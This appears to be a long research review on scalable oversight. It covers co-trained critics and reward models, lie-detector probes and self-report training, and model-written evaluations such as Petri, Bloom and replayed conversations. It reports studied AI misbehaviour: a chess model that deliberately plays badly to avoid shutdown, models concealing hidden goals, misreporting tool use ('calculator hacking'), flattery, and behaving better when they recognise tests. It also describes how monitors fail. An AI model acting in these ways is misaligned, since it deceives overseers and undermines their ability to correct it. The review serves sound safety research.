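*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in reward models. One model trained on a weaker model's preferences was 0.33 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on held-out comparisons from its own dataset, but 2.61 points less accurate on another dataset about helpfulness.

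### Drifting together

Training both models together doesn't ensure that they improve by any standard other than the one they share. If ECHO's external scorer favours some superficial feature, the critic earns rewards for recommending it and the agent for adding it. Their growing agreement would then look like progress, a risk that Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Under ECHO's instructions, the critic must also treat the official score as "absolutely correct and final", so it isn't supposed to report a fault in the scoring.

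The circularity is clearest in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025). A reward model first guides the training of a chat model. The method then labels the chat model's new answers as better than its old ones and retrains the reward model on those labels. If the chat model has learned to pad its answers because the reward model gave long answers high scores, this retraining teaches the reward model to prefer padding. Shi and colleagues remove doubtful pairs, but they use the old reward model to identify them.

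Still, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated training with a fixed reward model. The reward model also improved on a separate benchmark. These results came after only one update of the reward model, so they don't show what would happen over many rounds. The average answer grew from 1,943 to 2,177 characters after that update, which could be an early sign of drift or a result of more complete answers.

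Drift can also make a reviewer stop checking. In *PROVE* (2026), a reviewer's expected reward is $10p$ for approving work that has probability $p$ of being correct, and $10(1-p)$ for rejecting it. If 80% of the work is correct, approving everything earns 8 points per item on average and rejecting everything earns 2. The reward for approving without looking grows as the overseen model improves.

A penalty for wrong approvals helps only if it is large enough. With these rewards, it must exceed 30 points when 80% of the work is correct, and 180 points when 95% is, or approving everything will score higher than rejecting everything. The penalty needed therefore changes as the share of correct work changes during training, and *PROVE* notes that large penalties make rewards depend heavily on rare events. Its method trains on verified evidence instead.

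An outside anchor is a source of verdicts that neither model's training can change, such as a program checker or a person's judgement. Developers can use it in training to correct the overseer on the overseen model's latest outputs, as Han and colleagues did with their checker, or keep it out of training and use it to detect when the two models agree with each other but not with the outside standard. In a test by Kim and colleagues, three people compared texts from 50 prompts and preferred the writer trained with the updated critic on 36 and the one trained with the fixed critic on 5. This is better evidence of progress than a rising reward from the judge that trained the critic.

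A second AI judge is a weaker check, because it can make the same errors as the first. Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it chose the same best candidate as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of prompts. This agreement suggests only that the reward isn't specific to one judge.

Wang's results may show a shared error. An outside judge, GPT-6.1-SOL, gave real reasoning an average authenticity score of 0.66. When the critic chose the best of four generated versions, the judge gave its choices 0.82. Generated reasoning can't be more authentic than real reasoning, so the critic and the judge probably respond to some of the same features.

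An anchor also has to cover recent work. Suppose the company from the first section keeps a set of old patches with correct labels. Its reviewer could keep scoring well on that set while missing a new kind of fault in the coding model's latest patches. After each update, the company would need to sample new patches, label some with tests and human review, and keep part of that sample out of both models' training.

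## Lie detectors and self-reports: whose lies to train on

A lie detector that answers with a score or a single word has no exposure bias, but its developer still has to choose which lies to train it on. They can come from the overseen model, from another model, or from a person who makes them up. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which source is best, partly because they tested the detectors in different ways.

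Whether a statement should be labeled a lie depends on the model that made it as well as on the text. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. It takes a model's belief to be what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. The same false sentence can therefore be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. In one of the paper's datasets, Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." to 190 hazardous questions. That reply was a lie for the 78 questions it knew the answer to and true for the other 112.

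### Reading activations and asking questions

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* turns one such list, $h$, into a probability that the response is a lie:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant so that labelled lies score high and truthful responses score low. Training the probe doesn't change the overseen model. The probe might also catch a lie that leaves no sign in the text.

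However, a training set often has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Many different sets of weights can then separate its lies from its truths, including some that respond to something other than lying. Al Zami and colleagues cite earlier probes that had picked up on negation, writing style, or how predictable the text was. On the hazardous questions, a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more likely to be lies than the actual lies. A detector can score well on that dataset without being able to detect lying, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916.

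The other approach is to ask the model. A developer adds a question such as "Did you lie?" to the end of a conversation and fine-tunes the model to answer correctly. This detector can use anything the model can work out from the conversation. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so training the deployed model instead of a separate copy may also change its ordinary answers.

### A probe that decides who checks a response

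Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared probes trained on a model's own text with probes trained on text from elsewhere. Their team at FAR.AI, a research organisation, was testing a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors):

1. Train a probe on about 3,000 responses labelled truthful or deceptive, using activations from the model's middle layer at the end of each response.
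2. Run the probe on a much larger set of response pairs, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same prompt.
3. Send the responses it flags to an expensive labeller who can recognise lies, and the rest to a cheap labeller who often prefers them.
4. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences, and use it to train the chat model.

The researchers simulated the labellers. A truthful response has a value of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. With $R_d$ as the value of the lie and $R_t$ as the value of the truthful response, the chance that the lie wins is

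$$\frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_d}+e^{R_t}}.$$

A lie therefore wins 73% of the time if it isn't flagged and 12% of the time if it is. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the responses from the finished Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of those from the one with 405 billion.

The developer sets the probe's threshold to catch a chosen share of lies. A poor probe can still catch 90% of them, but only by flagging many truthful responses too.

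Hollinsworth and colleagues separately varied the text used to train the probe and the text used to fine-tune the chat model that the probe had to check. The prompts came from DolusChat, a dataset in which an assistant knows an awkward fact and a user asks a question that should bring it up. People or leading commercial models wrote the off-policy responses, which were short. For the on-policy data, the Llama model being trained wrote both the truthful and the deceptive response. The researchers plotted the false alarm rates without listing most of the exact figures, but they described the pattern.

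| Probe trained on | Text to check | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Others' text | Others' text | Fewest, with both the 8B and 70B models |
| Others' text | Model's own | Most, with both models; over half of truthful responses for 8B at high detection rates |
| Model's own | Others' text | Nearly as many as the worst case for 70B |
| Model's own | Model's own | About as few as the best case for 70B, up to 90% detection |

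Training the probe on the same kind of text it would later check mattered more than who had written the text. The probe did best when it was trained on text the model hadn't written and only had to check similar text, perhaps because those responses were shorter and followed instructions better. But a deployed chat model writes its own responses, so a developer can't choose that combination. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend training the probe on the model's own text whenever the fine-tuning data come from the model.

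Differences in how the activations were scaled may also have caused some of the false alarms. When the researchers trained a probe on others' text, they rescaled each number in the activations separately. For the model's own text, they used one scale for all the numbers, which they considered better suited to differences between training and test data. The probe with the most false alarms therefore had both mismatched text and the scaling they considered less suitable. Using the same scaling for every probe would show how much the text and the scaling each contributed.

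The mismatch had less effect on how honest the finished models were. For the 70B model, the four combinations gave similar rates of undetected deception, with most differences within the noise. The 8B model was less honest when fine-tuned on its own text, whichever probe the researchers used.

### False alarms on a different dataset

The probes also raised more false alarms when the subject matter changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on MASK, a dataset of about 1,000 cases in which a model is under pressure to deceive, and others on 612 simple true or false statements. They then used the probes on DolusChat. In FAR.AI's summary of the work, they report how often each probe flagged truthful responses when it caught 90% of lies.

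| Probe trained on | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple statements | 14% | Not reported |

These rates determine how much work the method saves. Suppose a company has 10,000 responses, 500 of them lies, and its probe catches 450 of the lies. The expensive labeller would receive about 480 responses at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, 1,780 at 14%, and more than 4,500 at 43%.

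False alarms didn't necessarily make the final model less honest, though. A cheaper version of SOLiD drops the expensive labeller and treats every flagged response as bad. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried it with an 8B model and a MASK probe that wrongly flagged about half of the truthful responses. The finished model was about as honest as one trained with the expensive labeller. The researchers suggest that clearly honest answers may still have earned better rewards than doubtful ones, but they didn't test this.

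### Lies on request

Llama rarely deceived users unprompted, so in these experiments the researchers usually obtained its "own lies" by adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response." Some of the resulting lies were theatrical. In one published example, the 8B model writes "laughs nervously" while reassuring a producer about a shoe advertising campaign that test audiences hadn't liked. In another, a larger model pretends to glance around the room. A probe could learn to recognise this theatrical style and still miss a plainly worded lie.

 

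Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on lies the models told without being told to, 271 from the 8B model and 122 from the 70B model. They measured how often a probe scored a lie above the truthful answer to the same prompt. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Probe trained on | 8B, unprompted lies | 70B, unprompted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Others' text | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Model's own text | 0.61 | 0.72 |

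The figures for instructed lies were between 0.90 and 1.00. Training on the model's own text improved detection of unprompted lies, especially for the larger model, but not enough to be useful. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of unprompted lies for the 8B model and 2% for the 70B model.

Some of these unprompted lies may not be lies. In one pair, an assistant is asked about the safety of donation shipments after explosives have passed through its checks. The "deceptive" response discloses this in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the probe gives them almost identical scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't treat the low figures as strong evidence that the probe is broken.

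### Kinds of lie the detector hasn't seen

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study for Anthropic by Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), tested whether training on a model's own lies would help a detector recognise unfamiliar ones. The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and looked for contradictions. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

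In one setting, a chess model reads that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high, then chooses a bad move and defends it when questioned. In another setting, examples in the prompt teach a model that a star marks the correct answer. The model picks a starred wrong answer and explains its choice without mentioning the star.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" with a single letter, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking a model without the fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more kinds of lie didn't improve transfer.

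Detectors did better when new lies resembled the ones they were trained on. Training on a false claim of inability in an ASCII task helped a detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting.

Larger models often did better with no training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, though the comparison may not be entirely fair because Qwen was apparently judging its own lies, not Gemma's. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, which may partly reflect leniency toward their own actions.

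In *Did you lie?*, Africa (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar trend. Across 31 open-weight models, four types of detector, including two probes, got better at detecting lies told on instruction as the models became more capable. Africa also found that many models trained specifically to lie didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, which makes earlier tests on them hard to interpret. Africa concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

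### Labels that changed on review

Hopkins and colleagues had trouble with their labels too. About 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with the full background information. Many of the relabeled examples involved sycophancy, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original labels had counted random changes in the user's direction as lies.

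The revised labels are probably better but still uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, but the samples contained only about ten examples or fewer. Its instructions were to look for contradictions with the evidence and not to infer intent. That makes the labels easier to apply, but a contradiction can come from confusion as well as deceit.

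A model may also be unable to tell why it gave an answer. If the star influenced its choice but not its later explanation, the model could be inventing a plausible reason without knowing the real one was different. Training it to answer "yes, I lied" would then require information it doesn't have, much like training a code critic to report a crash that only its teacher saw. Role-play poses a different problem, because the role may change what the model believes while playing it.

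The results show that training a detector on a model's own lies isn't enough to make it generalize, but they don't show whether another model's lies would work better or worse. Testing that would require another detector trained on the same kinds of lie from a different model, with equally reliable labels.

### Admitting mistakes the model wouldn't make

The third study trained a model to admit its errors. It builds on *self-report fine-tuning*. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) introduced this method with 770 short conversations in which GPT-4.1 answers a factual question, correctly half of the time and wrongly the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Training covers both the answer and the honest reply, so the model learns to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

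This carried over to very different situations. In one test, the model acted as a tutor with secret instructions to obtain the user's email address. The untrained model always denied having a hidden goal. After training, it admitted to hidden goals with an average F1 of 0.98 across four tasks, and it rarely confessed to a goal it didn't have. These figures measure whether the model disclosed its instructions, not whether it followed them.

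Chaurasia, Tan and Li asked in a 2026 follow-up whether the model could learn the same honesty from its own mistakes. They sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each of a large set of exam questions and kept the questions it answered correctly 40 to 80% of the time. They then made two versions of the training data with the same questions and conversation format, one using wrong answers the model had given and the other using wrong answers it never gave.

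In the concealment test, the researchers presented a correct or incorrect answer to the model as its own, told it to argue for that answer and hide any mistake, then asked whether the answer was true. The score is the confession rate for wrong answers minus the rate for correct ones, in percentage points. The factual test used questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

| Training | Concealment score | Factual errors |
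|---|---|---|
| None | About 5 | 9% |
| Model's own mistakes | 5 | 11% |
| Wrong answers it never gives | 48 | 48% |

The version trained on foreign errors was also much better at disclosing hidden goals. But it had learned to give wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, and the original training recipe produced a similar error rate of 43%. The untrained model's rate is less clear, because Chaurasia and colleagues describe it as "essentially 0%" in their introduction but report 9% in their results. Random variation between attempts could explain some errors on questions the model had once answered correctly, but the post doesn't reconcile the two figures.

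### Two explanations that failed

Perhaps the model believes its own mistakes, so admitting them doesn't teach it to admit something it knows is false. To test this, Chaurasia and colleagues trained one version on mistakes the model made often and another on mistakes it made rarely. They measured belief by the share of sampled answers that repeated the same mistake, which averaged 0.65 for the frequent mistakes and 0.13 for the rare ones. The two versions disclosed hidden goals about equally often, and much less often than a version trained on errors that weren't the model's own.

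I wouldn't rule out belief on this evidence. Even the rare mistakes came from questions the model often got wrong, so it may not have recognised them as false. The model's measured belief in the foreign answers was near zero, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of their origin. Li and colleagues also found a clear effect of belief in an earlier test, using questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was correct but contradicted its beliefs, mostly eliminated the transfer to hidden goals. Training it to report what it apparently believed restored much of the transfer.

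Chaurasia and colleagues also found that training on its own mistakes had taught the model to do more than reject its own answers. Both trained versions rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere. The version trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other version, and was also less honest about hidden goals.

A change in obedience could explain some of the difference. On both the concealment test and the hidden-goal tests, a model scores better if it disobeys an instruction to keep something secret. In the original study, GPT-4.1 followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions 72% of the time before self-report training and 61% after. Li and colleagues traced the decline to training on false answers. They thought the decline contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause. Chaurasia and colleagues don't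 report a similar measurement for their two versions.

Chaurasia and colleagues call the foreign errors off-policy because the original model never made them, while Li and colleagues call similar errors on-policy because training teaches the model to make them. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, leaving the false answers as fixed text, most of the transfer disappeared. Telling the model to give a false answer partly restored it. So the useful training may involve the model knowingly giving a false answer and then admitting it, which neither foreign text nor the model's ordinary mistakes provide on their own.

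All of these comparisons used one closed model, and Chaurasia and colleagues ran most versions with only one random seed. The result needs to be repeated on other models before developers can assume that training on errors the model didn't make itself is generally better.

### Choosing lies for a particular purpose

The studies are easier to reconcile once the developer's goal is clear. If the company with the coding model wants to catch it claiming to have run tests it never ran, it can use execution logs to identify the false claims and train a probe on the model's own true and false claims. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether each false claim was a lie or a lapse of memory. The FAR.AI results suggest that this probe would raise fewer false alarms than one trained on a stronger model's claims.

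If the company also wants to catch kinds of deception it hasn't anticipated, it can learn very little from good results on claims about tests. It would need to leave whole types of lie out of training and test on those, as Hopkins and colleagues did. Training on more natural examples might not help, since the surprisingly good transfer from foreign errors came from quite artificial conversations.

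A detector can even learn from lies that no model wrote. Al Zami and colleagues asked a model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details that no one had recorded. They put the same denial of knowledge into its reply each time, then used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as a detector. The denial was false only when the model knew the answer, so the detector couldn't rely on wording to identify the lies. On the hazardous questions, the detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials for two models and narrowly for a third, but failed for a fourth.

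They also built a detector by comparing a model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters. For three of four models, this detector transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. On Llama, a probe trained on several kinds of lie did about as well as this detector, excluding the hazardous questions, so variety may help probes more than it helped the fine-tuned Gemma models. Still, when Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

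Side effects depend mainly on which weights the training changes. A probe doesn't change the overseen model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't make those answers worse. A company could also train a copy of the model to self-report, use it for audits, and leave the deployed model unchanged. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy detected hidden goals nearly as well but recovered fewer details about them. It was also easier to mislead when the original model's instructions included an innocent cover story.

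## Evaluations written by models

Researchers need many scenarios to test a detector on kinds of lie it hasn't seen, or to test a chat model for flattery or sabotage, and they increasingly have models write these scenarios. A test written by the tested model may leave out faults that the model fails to detect, while one written by a stronger model may concentrate on situations that rarely come up.

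### Who does which job

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the approach on a large scale in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). For many of their tests, a language model wrote statements that a person with a certain trait, such as agreeableness, would accept or reject. A second model filtered out statements that didn't fit their labels. The researchers then asked the tested model whether it agreed with each statement and counted how often its answers matched the trait.

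Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 evaluation datasets. Human raters found the items relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. But checking items one at a time doesn't show whether a dataset is varied, or whether users would ever say such things to a model. Perez and colleagues also warned that a model's biases and gaps in understanding carry over into the tests it writes.

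Only the tested model can give the answers being tested. Every other job in the evaluation can be done by the tested model, another model from the same family or a stronger model, and each choice has its own risk.

| Job | Risk with the tested model or a relative | Risk with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Write questions or scenarios | Omits faults it doesn't recognise | Concentrates on faults the tested model doesn't have |
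| Filter out bad items | Keeps items it misunderstands | Drops clumsy items that resemble real requests |
| Supply the expected answers | Puts its own mistakes in the answer key | Makes fewer mistakes, but they go unchecked |
| Play the user and any tools | Misses chances to provoke the fault | Writes more polished messages than real users do |
| Score the responses | Is lenient towards similar models | Penalises a style it wouldn't use |

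Being good at answering questions doesn't make a model equally good at writing them. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write about 16,700 exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The correlation between a model's skill at answering and the quality of its questions was only 0.37, though few models did both. Automatic checks rejected 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions and 14.1% of a Qwen model's.

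### Petri and Bloom

Newer tools test models in whole conversations. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception.

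The next version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), used models from different families for these jobs. It ran each of 181 seed instructions with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges from different companies scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each tested model.

Capable models often recognise such scenarios as tests and may behave better because of it. The developers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sent implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. As a side effect, some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities for misbehaviour that the developers had made less obvious.

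Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It has four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user and any tools while the tested model responds.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a further model summarises the results.

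The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. Opus's scores were closest to the researchers' at the two ends of the scale. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and the team had refined its prompts by studying these two models' mistakes.

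Bloom also distinguished ordinary models from copies instructed to behave oddly, for nine of the ten behaviours tested. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as its altered copy.

Changing the model that writes or plays the scenarios can change the result a lot. When GPT-5 played the user, the scores for one odd behaviour differed by about 1 point between the ordinary and altered models, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user. A low score can therefore mean either that the tested model rarely misbehaves or that the model playing the user was poor at provoking it. GPT-5 seemed better than Opus at simulating coding environments, so no single model was best at every kind of scenario.

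Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. An add-on called Dish makes the tests more realistic by running the tested model with its real system prompt and the software it is deployed with.

### Replaying real conversations

Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of seeds. A developer that wants to know how often a new model will misbehave can start from real conversations instead. OpenAI described this approach in a December 2025 blog post, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a fuller study in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A third model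 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared replays of these conversations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The study didn't test how well model-written scenarios predicted these changes.

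Predicting the actual rates was harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In 11 of 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer than assuming no change, but they weren't better on average. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

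The earlier assistant turns in these conversations came from an older model, so they were off-policy for the new one. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If everything else had matched real use, the older conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Using an older model's conversations may have mattered so little because the method replaces only one reply, so the new model's mistakes could not build up over several turns.

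Replayed conversations also looked much less like tests. GPT-5.2 produced the replies, and a separate copy judged whether each conversation was an evaluation.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Model's reasoning mentions being tested for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

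Ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks were almost as easy to recognise, largely because of their exam-style format. Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the text. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had six models write replies for real conversations and judge one another's. All the judges rated Claude's transcripts as less test-like, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Using GPT-5.2 for every row of the table avoids this problem.

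Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools, because files and websites may have changed since the original. For coding work inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation at first mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it was then, a record of past tool responses and read-only network services.

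Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed chats from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were within roughly a factor of three on average for the three newest OpenAI models tested. The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour associated with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about tool use.

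Sheahan and Carroll separately ranked models from several companies by how often GPT-5.4 found any fault in their replies to WildChat users. For the 11 models that also had Petri results, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.973. Petri's invented scenarios may therefore predict which model behaves better in ordinary chats. But they also suggest another explanation for the match, that common faults such as poor refusals affect Petri's overall scores more than the serious misconduct it was designed to find.

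Invented scenarios are still necessary to test for rare dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that earlier models lacked.

### Scores on a family's own questions

Several controlled studies have examined whether models do better on questions they or their relatives wrote. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests and take one another's. Some tests were harder than others, so they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test. Their measure of bias is

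$$B=\frac{a_{\text{own}}}{\bar a_{\text{own}}}-\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{\bar a_{\text{human}}},$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $\bar a$ is the group's average, and the subscripts refer to the model's own test and one made by people. The average bias was 0.103 in mathematics. A model that was exactly average on the human test would therefore score about 66% on its own test when the group averaged 60%.

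They then had the model supply one part of the test at a time.

| Supplied by the tested model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Answer key only | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Most of the bias came from wrong answers in the key. This is the simplest kind of shared error, in which the model makes a mistake when writing the key, repeats it when taking the test, and gets a point for it. The row for the choice of questions is less certain, because another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered the questions in place of people.

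If shared wrong answers cause most of the bias, the bias should shrink when software determines the correct answers. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a version of a program satisfied a stated requirement, such as "2.0 or later". Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed the questions, and two independent programs had to agree on each answer. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 percentage points, while Gemini scored 14 points lower on its own family's questions.

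With only 60 questions from each family, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. Gemini may also have written the hardest questions. This would lower its score on its own questions and make the other families look better on theirs, since the questions used for comparison included Gemini's. The same problem affects a computer science test by Zheng and colleagues, in which the gaps ranged from 2.6 points in favour of GPT models' own questions to 9.1 points against Claude's.

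A model can have an advantage on test texts it wrote, even when an independent program does the scoring. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini, GPT and Claude models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then had each model translate all the texts into English. A separate scoring program ranked the three translations of each text. On average, each model placed 0.09 to 0.24 of a rank higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a rank, partly because judges tend to favour models like themselves.

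A model's advantage in translating its own texts seems to have depended partly on the language they were written in. The models wrote repetitive text in languages they knew poorly, and a model could translate its own odd phrases better than its rivals could. The advantage mostly disappeared when the original texts were in English. Choosing the most varied texts also reduced it.

The choice of model to write a test may also bias the results when the test is of overseers. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks judges by having them compare model-written conversations. It produced one ranking with GPT-5.5 as the writer and another with Claude Opus 4.7. The bias mostly affected whichever model had written the conversations. Leaving out both writers raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.917 to 0.979. By contrast, *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicting social roles,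 found no advantage for the writer when other models rebuilt the test.

### A test for flattery, written twice

Suppose the company from the first section wants to know whether its coding model tells programmers what they want to hear. The company has the coding model write one test and a stronger model write another. The test items below are invented.

| | Written by the tested model | Written by the stronger model |
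|---|---|---|
| Typical item | A programmer insists that a loop runs ten times, when it runs eleven | A senior engineer spends five turns defending a design that lets two processes write to the same file |
| Failure it can reveal | Agreeing with a plainly false claim | Dropping a sound objection under polite pressure |
| Failure it tends to omit | Praising a patch whose fault the model can't see | Agreeing with a hurried "looks fine, right?" about an everyday mistake |

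The coding model tends to overlook callers, so it is unlikely to write an item in which a programmer proudly presents a patch with that fault. If it wrote one by accident and also supplied the expected answer, it might list praise as the correct response.

The stronger model could write that item but may not think of it, because it seldom makes the mistake itself. The items it does write can give ambiguous results. If the coding model approves the engineer's design, it may be flattering the engineer or may not understand file conflicts.

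The company can separate these explanations by showing the coding model each design twice, once with the engineer's opinion and once without. Suppose the model approves 60% of the faulty designs without the opinion and 75% when the engineer defends them. Flattery then accounts for 15 percentage points, and the other 60 are faults the model would have missed anyway.

Replaying real requests for code review would add hurried messages and callers that someone forgot to update, as often as they occur in practice. The company would still need tests or programmers to identify the faulty patches, since real conversations aren't labeled with the correct answers.

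## When a matching distribution beats a better signal

Suppose the company with the coding model can afford only one training set for its reviewer. It could have the stronger model write and label all the patches, or it could collect patches from its own coding model and label them with something cheaper and less reliable, such as a thin set of tests. The better choice depends on how often the reviewer will see cases that the stronger model's patches leave out, such as forgotten callers.

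### A break-even share

Let $p$ be the share of cases in use that the teacher-made data do not cover. Switching to own-distribution data, here patches from the overseen model, raises accuracy by $G$ on those cases and lowers it by $L$ on the rest. Own data win when

$$pG>(1-p)L,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Training data | Covered cases | Uncovered cases | Overall if $p=0.1$ | Overall if $p=0.4$ |
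|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-made | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 | 0.810 |
| Own | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.848 |

Own data gain 0.20 on uncovered cases and lose 0.07 on covered ones, so they win once $p$ passes $0.07/0.27$, or about 0.26.

This calculation treats all errors alike. If a mistake on an uncovered case does five times as much harm as one on an ordinary case, the break-even share falls to about 6.5%. The calculation also needs figures that are hard to get. To learn that a teacher-trained reviewer scores 0.60 on forgotten callers, the company needs correctly labelled patches with forgotten callers. If it had enough of those, it could train the reviewer on them instead.

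Real cases can be partly covered, and $p$ changes whenever developers update the coding model. The formula also leaves out mixed training data, although Shum and colleagues got the best reward model for each coder by mixing that coder's own attempts with Claude's.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theorists call training on one kind of data for use on another *domain adaptation*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers. Leaving out a term that shrinks as samples grow, it is

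$$\epsilon_{\text{use}}(h)\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda.$$

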